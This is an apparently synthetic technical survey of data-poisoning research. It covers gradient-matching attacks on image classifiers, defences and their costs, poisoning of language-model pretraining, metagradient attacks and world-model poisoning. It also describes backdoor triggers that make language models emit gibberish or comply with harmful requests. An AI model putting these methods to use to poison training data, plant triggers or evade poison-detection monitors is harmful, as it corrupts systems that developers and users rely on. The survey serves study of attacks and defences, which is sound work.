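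The comparison with MetaPoison may overstate the difference between the two methods. MetaPoison's developers tuned it for epsilon = 8 and an additional colour shift, and Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that its settings may not suit larger bounds. However, Huang is an author of both papers, so a careless reimplementation is unlikely to explain the difference.

A public benchmark with 100 fixed scenarios, a 1% budget and epsilon = 8 provides a harder test. Four earlier attacks succeeded in at most 4% of cases on any of its three architectures. Gradient matching did much better, depending on which networks the attacker used to make the poisons:

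| Poisons made on | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: MobileNet-V2 | Victim: VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two networks of each type | 49% | 38% | 35% |

The low success on VGG11 in the first two rows came from the choice of surrogate. Once the surrogates included VGG11, the same search found poisons within the same bounds that worked on it.

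The attack also works on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Geiping and colleagues downloaded trained networks and made the poisons in less than four GPU hours. They estimate that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 GPU days, about 3,000 times as long. With 0.05% of the images poisoned and epsilon = 8, the attack succeeded on 80% of newly trained ResNet-18 networks. They trained one victim per target, so with ten targets that is eight successes. They also tested one target against Google's Cloud AutoML, with epsilon = 32. The wrong label came first in one of five runs and was among the top five answers in all of them.

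Gradient matching becomes less reliable when the attacker has several targets. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rate per target fell from 90% with one target to 65% with two and 36% with four. The targets' gradients have little in common, so each target gets a smaller share of the poisons.

### Defences and what they cost

Filters are meant to remove poisons before training, usually by detecting outliers in a network's features. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one class, then used a filter to remove the 500 that looked most unusual. The filter removed 248 poisons on average, whereas removing 500 images at random would have removed 200.

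They had more success with differentially private training, which limits the size of each gradient and adds random noise so that no single example has much influence. But reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. To save computation, they limited the gradient of each batch instead of each example, so this version does not provide the formal privacy guarantee. An attacker who knew the noise level could also regain some of the lost success by adding similar noise while making the poisons.

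Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, turned the attack into a defence. The defender randomly splits each batch into temporary poisons and targets, then runs five steps of gradient matching to alter the poisons so that training on them would make the network mislabel the targets. The network then trains on both groups with their correct labels. Five steps would be too few for an attacker, who has to guess the network's weights, but the defender can match gradients at the current weights.

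This defence reduced the success of gradient matching from 90% to 0% in 20 trials when three quarters of each batch were used as temporary poisons. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, and training took 4 hours and 14 minutes instead of 16 minutes. The attacker knew about the defence and made the poisons on a network trained with it. Geiping and colleagues also let the attacker simulate the defence during the search, but this made the poisons weaker because the optimisation became too difficult. The result is good evidence that the defence works against the attacks they tried, but it does not show that no harmful poisons exist within the bounds, since the attacker's search may have failed to find them.

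Studying which poisons matter led to a defence that needs less computation. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) tried different subsets of 500 gradient-matching poisons. They found that 40 of them (about 8%) were enough for the attack to succeed, and that the other 460 could not make it succeed without those 40. Most images cannot produce a gradient close enough to the target's within the perturbation bound. The few that do end up with gradients unlike those of other images in their class and unlike one another's.

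Their defence, EPIC, regularly groups the images in each class by gradient during training and drops any image that is alone in its group. The table shows their comparison of defences on the benchmark's poisons. Spectral signatures and activation clustering are filters that look for unusual patterns in a network's features. The version of training on poisons in the table uses half of each batch as temporary poisons.

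| Defence | Success, 40 epochs | Accuracy, 40 epochs | Time, 40 epochs | Success, 200 epochs | Accuracy, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 15 min | 45% | 95.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 40 min | 10% | 93.0% |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 31 min | 11% | 90.9% |
| Differentially private training | 2% | 70.3% | 16 min | 2% | 80.7% |
| Training on poisons | 1% | 90.7% | 2 h 2 min | not tested | not tested |
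| EPIC, mildest setting | 2.7% | 90.9% | 22 min | 2.3% | 92.5% |

EPIC offers the best combination of protection, accuracy and time in this comparison. However, Yang and colleagues used poisons made without knowledge of EPIC. They note that an attacker could try to make effective poisons with similar gradients, so that none is alone in its group, but they did not test such an attack.

The undefended results also show that longer training makes the same poisons more effective, so a defence that works for 40 epochs may not work for 200. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) reports a related problem for backdoor poisons, which teach a network to respond to a trigger pattern. Regularisation weakened the attack but lowered accuracy. Extending training from 90 to 450 epochs raised training accuracy again but also made the poisons more effective.

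Other defences change the images. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) adds noise to the training images, because a poison that has to match one particular gradient stops working when its pixels change slightly. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) passes each image through a network that encodes it using a fixed set of 512 codes, which removes much of the fine detail that poisons rely on. In its tests, which included gradient matching with 1% poison, JPEG compression alone, which takes very little computation, limited attacks to a success rate of at most 1.78%. Cropping and flipping also looked effective until the attacker included them in the search, so a convincing test of compression would let the attacker include it too.

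A defender can also look for evidence of an attack. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes a statistical test that detected Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 in experiments with 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models. Finding the responsible images after training is harder. Influence functions use the exact formula for the change in the weights to estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. According to *Delta-Influence*, the leading approximations of these functions for deep networks often fail to identify the poisons, and methods for removing the poisons' effect from a trained model work poorly when the defender has found only a few of them.

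### Gradient matching on language-model training data

Text is harder to optimise with gradients because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) optimise probabilities instead. At each position in a poison text, the search adjusts the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) and gives the model an average of the tokens' numerical representations, weighted by these probabilities. The average changes smoothly, so gradients exist. The attacker then samples actual tokens from the optimised probabilities.

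A data owner can use gradient matching to check whether someone has trained a model on the owner's text. The owner chooses a secret prompt of random tokens and a random secret response, then makes poison texts whose training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that would teach a model to give that response to the prompt. Neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data. The owner later gives the suspect model the prompt and checks whether the response tokens are among its most likely predictions. For a model that was not trained on the poison texts, the chance that a given response token is in the top 20 predictions is about 1 in 2,500.

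Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with different starting weights from the network they used to make the poisons. Poisons made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. For the largest model and four secrets with five response tokens each, the probability of such a good match by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Performance on standard language benchmarks did not change significantly.

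Poisons also transferred between model sizes, and larger surrogates produced better ones. On a 135-million-parameter victim, the probability of the result arising by chance was 8 × 10⁻⁴ with poisons from a model of the same size and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ with poisons from the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The attacker could have used the same texts in both cases, so the search on the small model had missed much better poisons. MetaPoison's search on VGG13 also missed better poisons.

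However, these poisons are easy to remove. They read as gibberish, and a standard quality classifier marked every one as low quality. The method shows that gradient matching can work in language-model pretraining, but it loses the main advantage of Witches' Brew, whose poisons look normal. Bouaziz and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the victim's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and did not test the attack without that knowledge.

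*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses influence functions to estimate how a small change to a training example would move the final weights, with an approximate inverse Hessian at one trained network. It then chooses the change that most increases the probability of the desired behaviour. Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix turns the objective into the inner product of the two gradients, which is gradient matching without the adjustment for length. Infusion therefore adds curvature information to gradient matching but still relies on a single weight vector.

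On CIFAR-10, Rosser and colleagues altered 100 of 45,000 images and retrained the network for one epoch, starting from a late stage of its original training. This is a much easier setting for the attacker than training from scratch. Across 2,000 pairs of image and target class, the rate at which the network predicted the target class rose from 10% to 37%. The initial rate had to be 10% because they paired each image with all ten classes and the network predicts only one. The edits transferred poorly between two architectures. In a small language model trained on children's stories, they shifted probabilities but only sometimes changed the predicted word. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that Infusion's reliable effects are limited to images and that its effects on language models fade with longer training.

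*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) returns to differentiating through training. It trains a text generator by reinforcement learning, using hypergradients to reward each generated example for its effect on the model that trains on it. The calculation covers several training steps and accounts for the victim's optimiser, so it does not depend on matching gradients at one weight vector.

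Some attackers don't need this optimisation. The model CLIP learns from images and their captions, typically collected from the web. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) considers an attacker who adds images with captions that describe the wrong class. Witches' Brew had to imitate the gradient of a mislabelled target because a person might check the labels, but an attacker can supply the mislabelled target itself if nobody checks the captions.

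## Lowering a deep network's overall accuracy: exact gradients and smoother training

MetaPoison often made a network misclassify one chosen image, but it lowered overall accuracy by only a few percentage points. To lower accuracy by ten points on a test set of 10,000 images, an attacker must cause 1,000 more mistakes on images they have never seen. The victim also still trains on thousands of clean images, and a deep network can often fit some odd examples without changing its other predictions. In 2022, Lu and colleagues added one mislabelled digit to a training set for every clean one, and the accuracy of two neural networks fell by only 0.1 and 0.07 percentage points.

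An attack published in 2025 did far more damage with a much smaller budget. It computed the exact hypergradient through a whole training run, but this gradient was useful only after the researchers changed how the network trains.

### The attacker as leader

In Lu and colleagues' leader-follower attack, the victim takes 20 steps of gradient descent on the clean and poisoned data, and the attacker then takes one step to increase the validation loss. The attacker computes this step by applying the exact formula for convex learners, −MᵀH⁻¹∇w F, at the victim's current weights and solving the linear system by conjugate gradients. For a deep network, the result is only an approximation.

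Lu and colleagues' attack adjusts the weights of a second network, which turns clean images and their labels into poisons, instead of adjusting pixels directly. They first train this network to reproduce its input, so that the poisons resemble ordinary images, and they keep the correct labels. Adjusting the weights changes all the poisons together, and a larger budget doesn't increase the running time. The 2017 attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues optimises poisons one at a time. With a 3% budget against a convolutional network on MNIST, it took 2,153 hours and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points, while Lu and colleagues' attack took 75 hours and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points.

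When the attacker maximised the victim's training loss instead of its validation loss, the convolutional network's accuracy rose by 0.42 points. When the defender moved first, the attack lowered accuracy by only 0.47 points.

The search did not find the best poisons even with a convex victim. Poisons made on logistic regression lowered that model's accuracy by 2.79 points, while poisons made on the convolutional network lowered it by 3.22 points.

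### Aiming at a chosen set of bad weights

In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) first looked for harmful weights by changing the convolutional network's weights directly, without poison. A change about half as large as the weights lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. The 2022 poisons had moved the weights further, by about 74% of their size, but lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points. Very harmful weights therefore exist near the clean ones, but the poisons had not led the victim to them.

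Their new attack, Gradient Canceling, starts from a set of bad weights and looks for poisons that would make training stop there. Let g_D be the average gradient of the clean data at the bad weights, g_P the average gradient of the poisons, and ε the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. The attacker minimises

½‖g_D + ε g_P‖².

If this reaches zero, the bad weights are a stationary point of the victim's training loss. The attacker never has to simulate training, but the victim's training may not end at that stationary point.

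For some bad weights, the budget is too small whatever the poisons look like. In two-class logistic regression, if all the weights are scaled up by the same factor, the slope of an example's loss with respect to that factor starts at −t/(1 + eᵗ), where t is the example's score times its label. This slope is never below about −0.28. If the clean data have an average slope of 0.14 at the bad weights, because larger weights would make the model's mistakes more confident, the poisons have to cancel it, so the attacker needs at least one poison for every two clean examples. In general, the threshold for ε is about 3.6 times the clean slope. Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because the attacker can make a single point's gradient as large as needed by placing the point far enough away.

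An attacker can lower the threshold by choosing weights that give less confident predictions. Halving all the weights of a logistic regression model lowers its confidence but leaves its predicted labels unchanged. For one MNIST target, halving the weights reduced the estimated threshold from 1.15 to 0.54, and a 3% budget then lowered accuracy by 44 points instead of 23.

The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy are lost when the attacker adds 3% poison. To include gradient matching in the comparison, Lu and colleagues adapted it to lower overall accuracy.

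| Data and victim | Clean accuracy | Attack of 2022 | Gradient matching | Gradient Canceling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 | 3.33 | 22.97 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 | 2.01 | 9.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 6.01 | 13.73 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 4.42 | 5.53 | 13.22 |

The bad weights chosen for ResNet-18 would have lowered accuracy by 21.69 points. The estimated threshold for reaching them was 1.29 poisons per clean image. This estimate uses the two-class formula. The version proved for ten classes gives a threshold about four times lower, but that is still far above the attack's 3%. The attack therefore could not have reproduced those weights. It still caused more than half of the accuracy loss they would have caused, which suggests that a target can usefully guide the search even when the attack cannot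 reach it.

These poisons could have pixel values that no real image has. When Lu and colleagues clipped the MNIST poisons to the range of the clean data, the accuracy loss fell from 9.55 points to 5.87 on the convolutional network and by half on logistic regression. Clipping also made the poisons harder to filter out. Sever, a defence that removes points with unusual gradients, recovered 4.0 of the 9.55 points lost to the unclipped poisons but only 1.5 of the 5.87 lost to the clipped ones.

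Another defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training data among many models and combines their predictions by voting. With 1,200 models, it reduced the accuracy lost to a 0.8% attack on the convolutional network from 2.77 points to 1.66. But it also lowered accuracy on clean data by 3.6 points, more than the attack did without the defence.

### Recomputing training states instead of storing them

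Gradient Canceling avoids the inner problem, whereas Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, differentiate through the whole training run. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few training states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of training, rather than storing every state or running training in reverse. A state consists of the weights and anything else the optimiser keeps, such as the velocity in momentum. The method works only if training is deterministic, so they fix the order of the data, the random changes to the images and every other source of randomness.

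For example, suppose training takes seven steps, from state 0 to state 7.

1. Train from state 0 to state 7, saving states 0, 4 and 6 along the way. This takes seven steps.
2. Compute the gradient of the validation loss at state 7, then differentiate backwards through the step from 6 to 7.
3. Run one step from state 4 to recover state 5. Differentiate through the steps from 5 to 6 and from 4 to 5.
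4. Run three steps from state 0 to recover states 2 and 3, and save both. Differentiate through the steps from 3 to 4 and from 2 to 3.
5. Run one step from state 0 to recover state 1. Differentiate through the last two steps.

The total is 12 training steps instead of seven, but with at most four states in memory instead of eight. The example repeatedly cuts the run into two segments. With k segments at each level and n states in total, the number of saved states grows in proportion to k × log_k(n), and the number of training steps grows in proportion to n × log_k(n). The table shows the exact counts for a run with 1,024 states.

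| Method | Training steps | Most states stored at once |
|---|---|---|
| Store every state | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| REPLAY with k = 32 | 1,984 | 63 |
| REPLAY with k = 2 | 5,120 | 11 |

The attacker must also differentiate through each step once, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues still used the method on models with up to two billion parameters.

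A gradient that covers the whole training run can avoid the short-horizon bias that Wu, Ren and colleagues found in choosing learning rates. Engstrom and colleagues started from a poor constant learning rate, followed the full gradient for 50 steps, and reached a schedule that matched the best of more than 1,000 from a grid search.

### When an exact gradient is useless

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the gradients were often infinite and generally did not help the search. One possible cause of the infinite gradients is that the backward pass multiplies the sensitivity r by I − ηH for each step of gradient descent. If the step size is 0.1 and the loss has a curvature of −1 in some direction, the factor in that direction is 1.1. After 1,000 such steps, r would be about 2.5 × 10⁴¹ times larger in that direction, which is too large for a standard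 32-bit floating-point number.

A single step of the optimiser Adam can also produce an infinite derivative. Adam divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. To prevent this, Engstrom and colleagues add a small positive number under the root.

Finite gradients can be useless too. The reduced objective of a deep network can jump, and even where it is continuous it can be very rough. Consider

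f(z) = z + 0.01 sin(1000z).

This function rises steadily apart from ripples of height 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11 and is negative at almost half of all points. An attacker who takes large steps to increase f will often go the wrong way. With very small steps, the search stops at the top of the nearest ripple. The gradient is exact in both cases, but it describes the ripple instead of the overall rise.

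Optimisation theorists measure this problem by how fast the gradient changes. A function is β-smooth if moving a distance d changes its gradient by at most βd. A gradient step of size 1/β then always improves the objective, unless the gradient is zero. In the example, β is 10,000, so the guarantee covers only steps too small to cross a ripple.

### Measuring and improving metasmoothness

Engstrom and colleagues call the corresponding property of a training procedure metasmoothness. Let f(z) be the validation loss after training with outer choice z, let v be a direction in which to change z, and let h be a small number. The average slope over a short distance is

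Δ(z) = [f(z + hv) − f(z)]/h,

and the measure of metasmoothness is

S = |Δ(z + hv) − Δ(z)|/h.

A small S means that the slope changes little and training is smooth. Calculating S requires three training runs, at z, z + hv and z + 2hv, but no hypergradients, so a numerical error in REPLAY cannot affect the result.

Because S is hard to interpret and depends on the chosen loss, Engstrom and colleagues use a second measure based on the trained weights. They compare the weights from the same three runs and record whether each weight moved in the same direction both times. The score is an average that counts +1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, with each weight counted in proportion to its net change across the three runs. A score of 1 is the smoothest possible. Suppose one weight goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.5 and another from 0 to 0.3 to 0.1. Their net changes are 0.5 and 0.1,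 so the score is (0.5 − 0.1)/0.6, or about 0.67. The measure is somewhat lenient, because a weight that moves away and comes back has a small net change and hardly counts.

They tested different ways of training ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. The outer choice was a change to the pixels of 1,000 training images, and they measured smoothness in one random direction. Standard training was not smooth. Training was smoother when the network was wider, when it applied batch normalisation before the activation function instead of after it, and when the output of the last layer was scaled down. For the poisoning experiment, they also replaced max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small region of the image, so its slope jumps when a different value becomes the largest.

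The smoothest versions lost little accuracy. The score strongly predicted how far REPLAY's gradients could raise the validation loss, even though it was computed from a single direction at a single point.

### From 92% to 78%

For the attack, Engstrom and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. The attacker could replace 1,000 training images (2.5%) but could not choose which ones. The attacker knew the rest of the training set and the victim's training procedure, which used a smooth version of ResNet-9. Pixel values had to stay in the normal range for images, but there was no perturbation bound, so the poisons did not have to look natural. The formulation also lets the attacker optimise the labels, so this is not a clean-label attack.

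The poisons start as ordinary training images. In each round, the attacker trains a new network from random weights on newly shuffled data that includes the current poisons. REPLAY then computes how the loss on a batch of validation images changes with each pixel value in the poisons. The attacker moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that increases this loss and returns any invalid values to the allowed range. Because the starting weights and data order change every round, the attacker cannot tune the poisons to one particular training run.

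Test accuracy fell from about 92% to 78%, so the network made nearly three times as many mistakes. According to Engstrom and colleagues, a single-layer neural network trained on the clean data reaches 83%. Gradient Canceling, which they considered the strongest earlier attack, reduced accuracy only to 91% under the same limits.

On this basis, Engstrom and colleagues call their attack an order of magnitude better, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference. They attribute Gradient Canceling's weak result to the limit on pixel values. On MNIST, however, a similar limit removed only a third to a half of the attack's effect, whereas here the drop in accuracy shrank from the 13.73 points reported in 2023 to less than one. The two tests also used different networks and training procedures. Engstrom and colleagues did not run the 2022 attack, whose poisons looked much like ordinary images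 and lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points with a 3% budget. The new attack lowered accuracy by two to three times that amount.

Still, the result shows that the earlier search failed because it lacked good directions, at least on this network. Gradient Canceling missed much more harmful poisons within the same limits. Even the poisons that produced 78% may not be the worst possible.

### Victims who train in the ordinary way

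An attacker cannot make the victim use a smooth training procedure. Engstrom and colleagues therefore put the same poisons into the training data of a standard version of the network, without the changes that improve smoothness. Its accuracy fell 10.2 points, from 92.8% to 82.6%, which is about 70% of the drop in the smoother network.

This suggests that smoothness matters mainly for the search. The attacker can make the poisons on a smooth surrogate, where gradients are useful, and then use them against a network on which the same search would probably have failed. MetaPoison's poisons likewise worked better against VGG13 when they were made on other networks.

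However, the standard victim was closely related to the surrogate and trained on the same clean images. Engstrom and colleagues did not test a victim with a different architecture or an attacker who had only similar data. They also did not test defences, and because the perturbations were unbounded, a person or a filter might recognise the poisons.

The length of training could matter as well. With batches of 250 images, the victim took about 1,900 steps if it trained for 12 epochs, as the main text states, or 2,900 if it trained for 18, as the settings list states. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) studies different attacks on short training runs with handwritten digits. One, which only reorders the training data, lowered accuracy by one to two points after the first epoch. Another caused an early loss of accuracy that largely disappeared before training ended. Those attacks target the start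 of training. Engstrom and colleagues optimised their poisons for the result at the end, so the effect may last longer, but only a test with longer training would settle this.

Later work has used REPLAY to measure the influence of training data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the gradient of a model's output with respect to the weight of each training example in the loss. If that gradient is 0.02 for some example, removing the example should change the output by about −0.02. By standard measures, these predictions are almost exact. *GUILD* (2026) applies the method to imitation learning, measuring how each recorded trajectory affects the trained system's behaviour. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that a single gradient gives predictions for removing any subset of the data.

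These predictions are easier to get right than an attack, because the researchers can fix the starting weights and the order of the data, neither of which a poisoner knows. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) finds that even with both fixed, whether the predictions are valid depends on how the model trains, and traces this to smoothness.

Computation also remains a limit for large models. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) extends the approach to bigger models by differentiating over segments of training instead of whole runs. This saves computation but loses some of the long-range information that distinguished REPLAY from shorter unrolling.

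## Two ways to avoid differentiating through training: penalty methods and fixed poisons

REPLAY gives an exact gradient, but the attacker has to rerun much of the training for every step of the search, and the gradient helps only if the training procedure is smooth enough. Two other approaches do not differentiate through training. Penalty methods treat the victim's weights as extra variables in the attacker's optimisation problem and add a penalty for weights that training would not produce. Fixed poisons need no optimisation, because the attacker writes examples of the behaviour they want.

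### From an inner problem to a penalty

Let G*(x) be the lowest value of G for a given outer choice x. The gap

q(x, y) = G(x, y) − G*(x)

is never negative, and it is zero exactly when y is a best response. The condition "y minimises G(x, ·)" therefore means the same as q(x, y) ≤ 0. A numerical search rarely reaches zero exactly, so it accepts any y for which G exceeds its minimum by almost nothing. The last step moves the gap into the objective:

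minimise F(x, y) + λ q(x, y) over x and y together.

The larger the penalty weight λ, the more it costs to choose a y that is not a best response.

This objective needs only first derivatives. The slope of G* in x looks difficult, because the minimiser y* moves when x does. But the slope of G in y is zero at y*, so a small movement of y* has no first-order effect, just as in unconstrained min-max problems. If the minimiser is unique, the slope of the gap in x is

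∇x G(x, y) − ∇x G(x, y*).

The search therefore keeps two sets of inner variables. It trains y* on G alone and adjusts y to lower F and the gap together.

Suppose the victim averages nine numbers with mean 0 and one poison p, so that training gives w = p/10. The attacker wants w to be 1 but prefers a small poison, and so minimises F = (w − 1)² + (p/10)². At any w, the victim's mean squared loss exceeds its minimum for that p by (w − p/10)². The exact solution is p = 5, which gives w = 0.5 and F = 0.5. The table shows the corresponding results for the penalised objective.

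| Penalty weight λ | Poison p | w in the search | w after real training | F in the search | F after real training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 4.98 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.495 | 0.500 |

With λ = 1, the search settles on a weight that training would never produce from that poison, so the attack looks much better than it is. With λ = 100, the answer is almost exact, but gradient descent needs much smaller steps to reach it. This is because, with p in units of ten, the curvature in the steepest direction is 201 times that in the flattest, compared with 3 times for λ = 1.

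Deep networks add two complications. First, nobody knows G*(x), so the search uses the loss that y* reaches after some number of training steps. If that training stops early or in a poor local minimum, the estimated gap is too small and the penalty too weak. Second, the attacker's search chooses y as well as x, so it solves the optimistic version of the problem, while a real victim's training may reach a different inner solution.

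Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, applied penalties to deep networks by penalising the squared length of the inner gradient instead of the gap and slowly increasing the penalty weight. Differentiating the penalty requires Hessian-vector products but no inverse Hessian. They prove convergence only to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a problem in which the inner gradient is zero, so the method can converge to a stationary point that is not a solution. To discourage this, they add a multiple of the inner loss, which they gradually phase out.

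In the main poisoning test, a single altered image had to make a classifier confuse a dog with a fish. The penalty method needed smaller changes to the image than feature collision did. However, the victim retrained only the network's last layer, so the inner problem was convex. The test on noisy labels was closer to deep learning. With half the CIFAR-10 training labels corrupted, using the penalty method to weight the examples gave 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for a method that approximately solves the linear system in the hypergradient formula.

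### An attack on learned world models

A world model is a network that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. An agent can plan with it by simulating many sequences of actions and carrying out the first action of the best one. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies an attacker who alters the data on which the victim fine-tunes such a model. The attacker wants to lower the agent's return (its total reward) in the real environment.

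This problem has three levels. The attacker chooses the data, fine-tuning turns the data into a world model, and the planner turns the world model into actions. Hu and colleagues consider it intractable as a whole, so their attack, SWAAP, splits it in two.

The first stage searches directly for a harmful world model, ignoring the data. The outer choice is the model's weights, and F is the agent's return in the real environment plus a term that grows with the model's prediction error. The inner choice is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, chosen to maximise return in the imagined environment. The gap q is the best return any policy can earn in the imagined environment minus the current policy's return there. Hu and colleagues estimate the best return by improving a copy of the policy for 30 steps.

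They don't fix the penalty weight in advance. At every step they set it to

λ = max(0, ½ − (∇F · ∇q)/‖∇q‖²),

which is the smallest weight that makes the step reduce the gap at a required rate. If following the gradient of F would already close the gap fast enough, λ is zero.

The search also requires the gradient of the return with respect to the world model's weights. For a model that predicts probabilities, Hu and colleagues derive a formula that multiplies the gradient of each transition's log-probability by the reward and future value that follow it. Changing the weights to raise the return therefore makes transitions to valuable states more likely. In their experiments, the models predict a single next state, so Hu and colleagues differentiate the value of that state instead.

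In the second stage, the attacker looks for data that will produce the harmful model. The attacker selects the recorded transitions that fit this model worst and changes their next states by gradient matching, so that fine-tuning moves the victim's weights towards those of the harmful model. A second term keeps each change about as large as the clean model's ordinary prediction error. The attack therefore uses the penalty method for the link between model and planner, but still relies on gradients at a single set of weights for the link between data and model. The first stage takes one to two hours on one GPU and the second about ten minutes.

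### How much damage the world-model attack did

The main victim was TD-MPC2, an agent for simulated robots. Its world model had been trained on a million clean transitions, and the attacker could alter 500 of the 5,000 transitions used for fine-tuning. The next table gives the average return over ten runs for four of the 12 tasks. For the random-target column, the second stage used a randomly distorted model as its target instead of the one from the first stage. For the last column, the attacker directly replaced the victim's world model with the target.

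| Task | Clean | Random target | SWAAP | Model replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Dog, running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Robot arm, football | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 1,555 |
| Robot arm, pushing | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |

Across all 12 tasks, SWAAP lowered the return by 4% to 25%. It did more damage than the random target on ten tasks and less on two. On pushing, one of those two, the random target's poisons were no more conspicuous, so the search for a harmful model made the attack less effective. On walking, the first stage found a very harmful model, but the poisoned data achieved only about a sixth of that model's effect. Hu and colleagues point out that the first stage does not account for how easily data can produce its target.

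These figures come from a cautious setting that favours stealth. With a looser setting on the walking task, the return fell from 866 to 521. Copying the target model's predictions into the data, without gradient matching, lowered it only to 727. TRIM, one of the defences against regression attacks, lowered the return under SWAAP further, to 183. Hu and colleagues suspect that TRIM removed clean transitions. Returns in these smaller tests varied by hundreds of points between episodes, so the differences are approximate.

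The monitor used for detection adds up prediction errors along each trajectory. On the pushing task, it ranked a poisoned trajectory above a clean one 86% of the time when the attacker put little weight on stealth, but only 51% of the time, close to chance, at the main setting.

The attack assumes that the attacker knows the victim's architecture, starting weights and fine-tuning loss, can write to its data store, and can collect clean data from the same environment. Most tests also alter the network's internal encoding of the next state, not the raw observation. In a preliminary test without the victim's exact weights, the attacker used a model trained on football to attack a victim trained on many tasks. The victim's return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on football and from 1,290 to 1,064 on pushing, but both differences are smaller than the spread between episodes.

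### Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used fixed poisons instead of searching for them. They wanted a language model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger string appeared and to behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

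They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. They trained each configuration three times with each of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random positions in the data, for 72 models in total.

They measured success by comparing the perplexity of text generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it, and an increase of 50 means the text is noticeably broken. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model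 and 0.00016% for the largest.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the test was coarse. The number needed could lie anywhere between 100 and 250, so it could differ between sizes by up to a factor of 2.5 without the test detecting it.

Other experiments showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poison shares from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisons the model had seen. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well this attack worked.

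### Why a trigger needs no optimisation

An attacker who can put the trigger and the response in the same document doesn't have to predict the effect of training, because training on the document teaches the behaviour directly. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so it provides almost no counterexamples.

A small regression shows why the number of poisons matters more than their share of the training data. Suppose a victim model predicts w for every input and adds v if the input contains the trigger. It is trained on n clean inputs with target 0 and k poisons with target 10, and minimises the total squared error plus 100(w² + v²). With 250 poisons, v is 7.09 for 10,000 clean inputs and 7.14 for a million. With either number of clean inputs, v is about 5 for 100 poisons and about 8.3 for 500. If the 250 poisons don't contain the trigger, they can act only through w, which is 0.24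 with 10,000 clean inputs and 0.0025 with a million, because every clean input pulls w towards zero.

The same model predicts that clean data can strengthen a trigger. With no clean inputs, nothing distinguishes the two weights, so the penalty divides the effect equally and v is only 4.2. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, propose a similar regression to explain such an effect in real networks. They trained a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the wrong label 7, along with correctly labelled images of other digits. When they put the patch on test images of those other digits, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised the rate to 60.5%.

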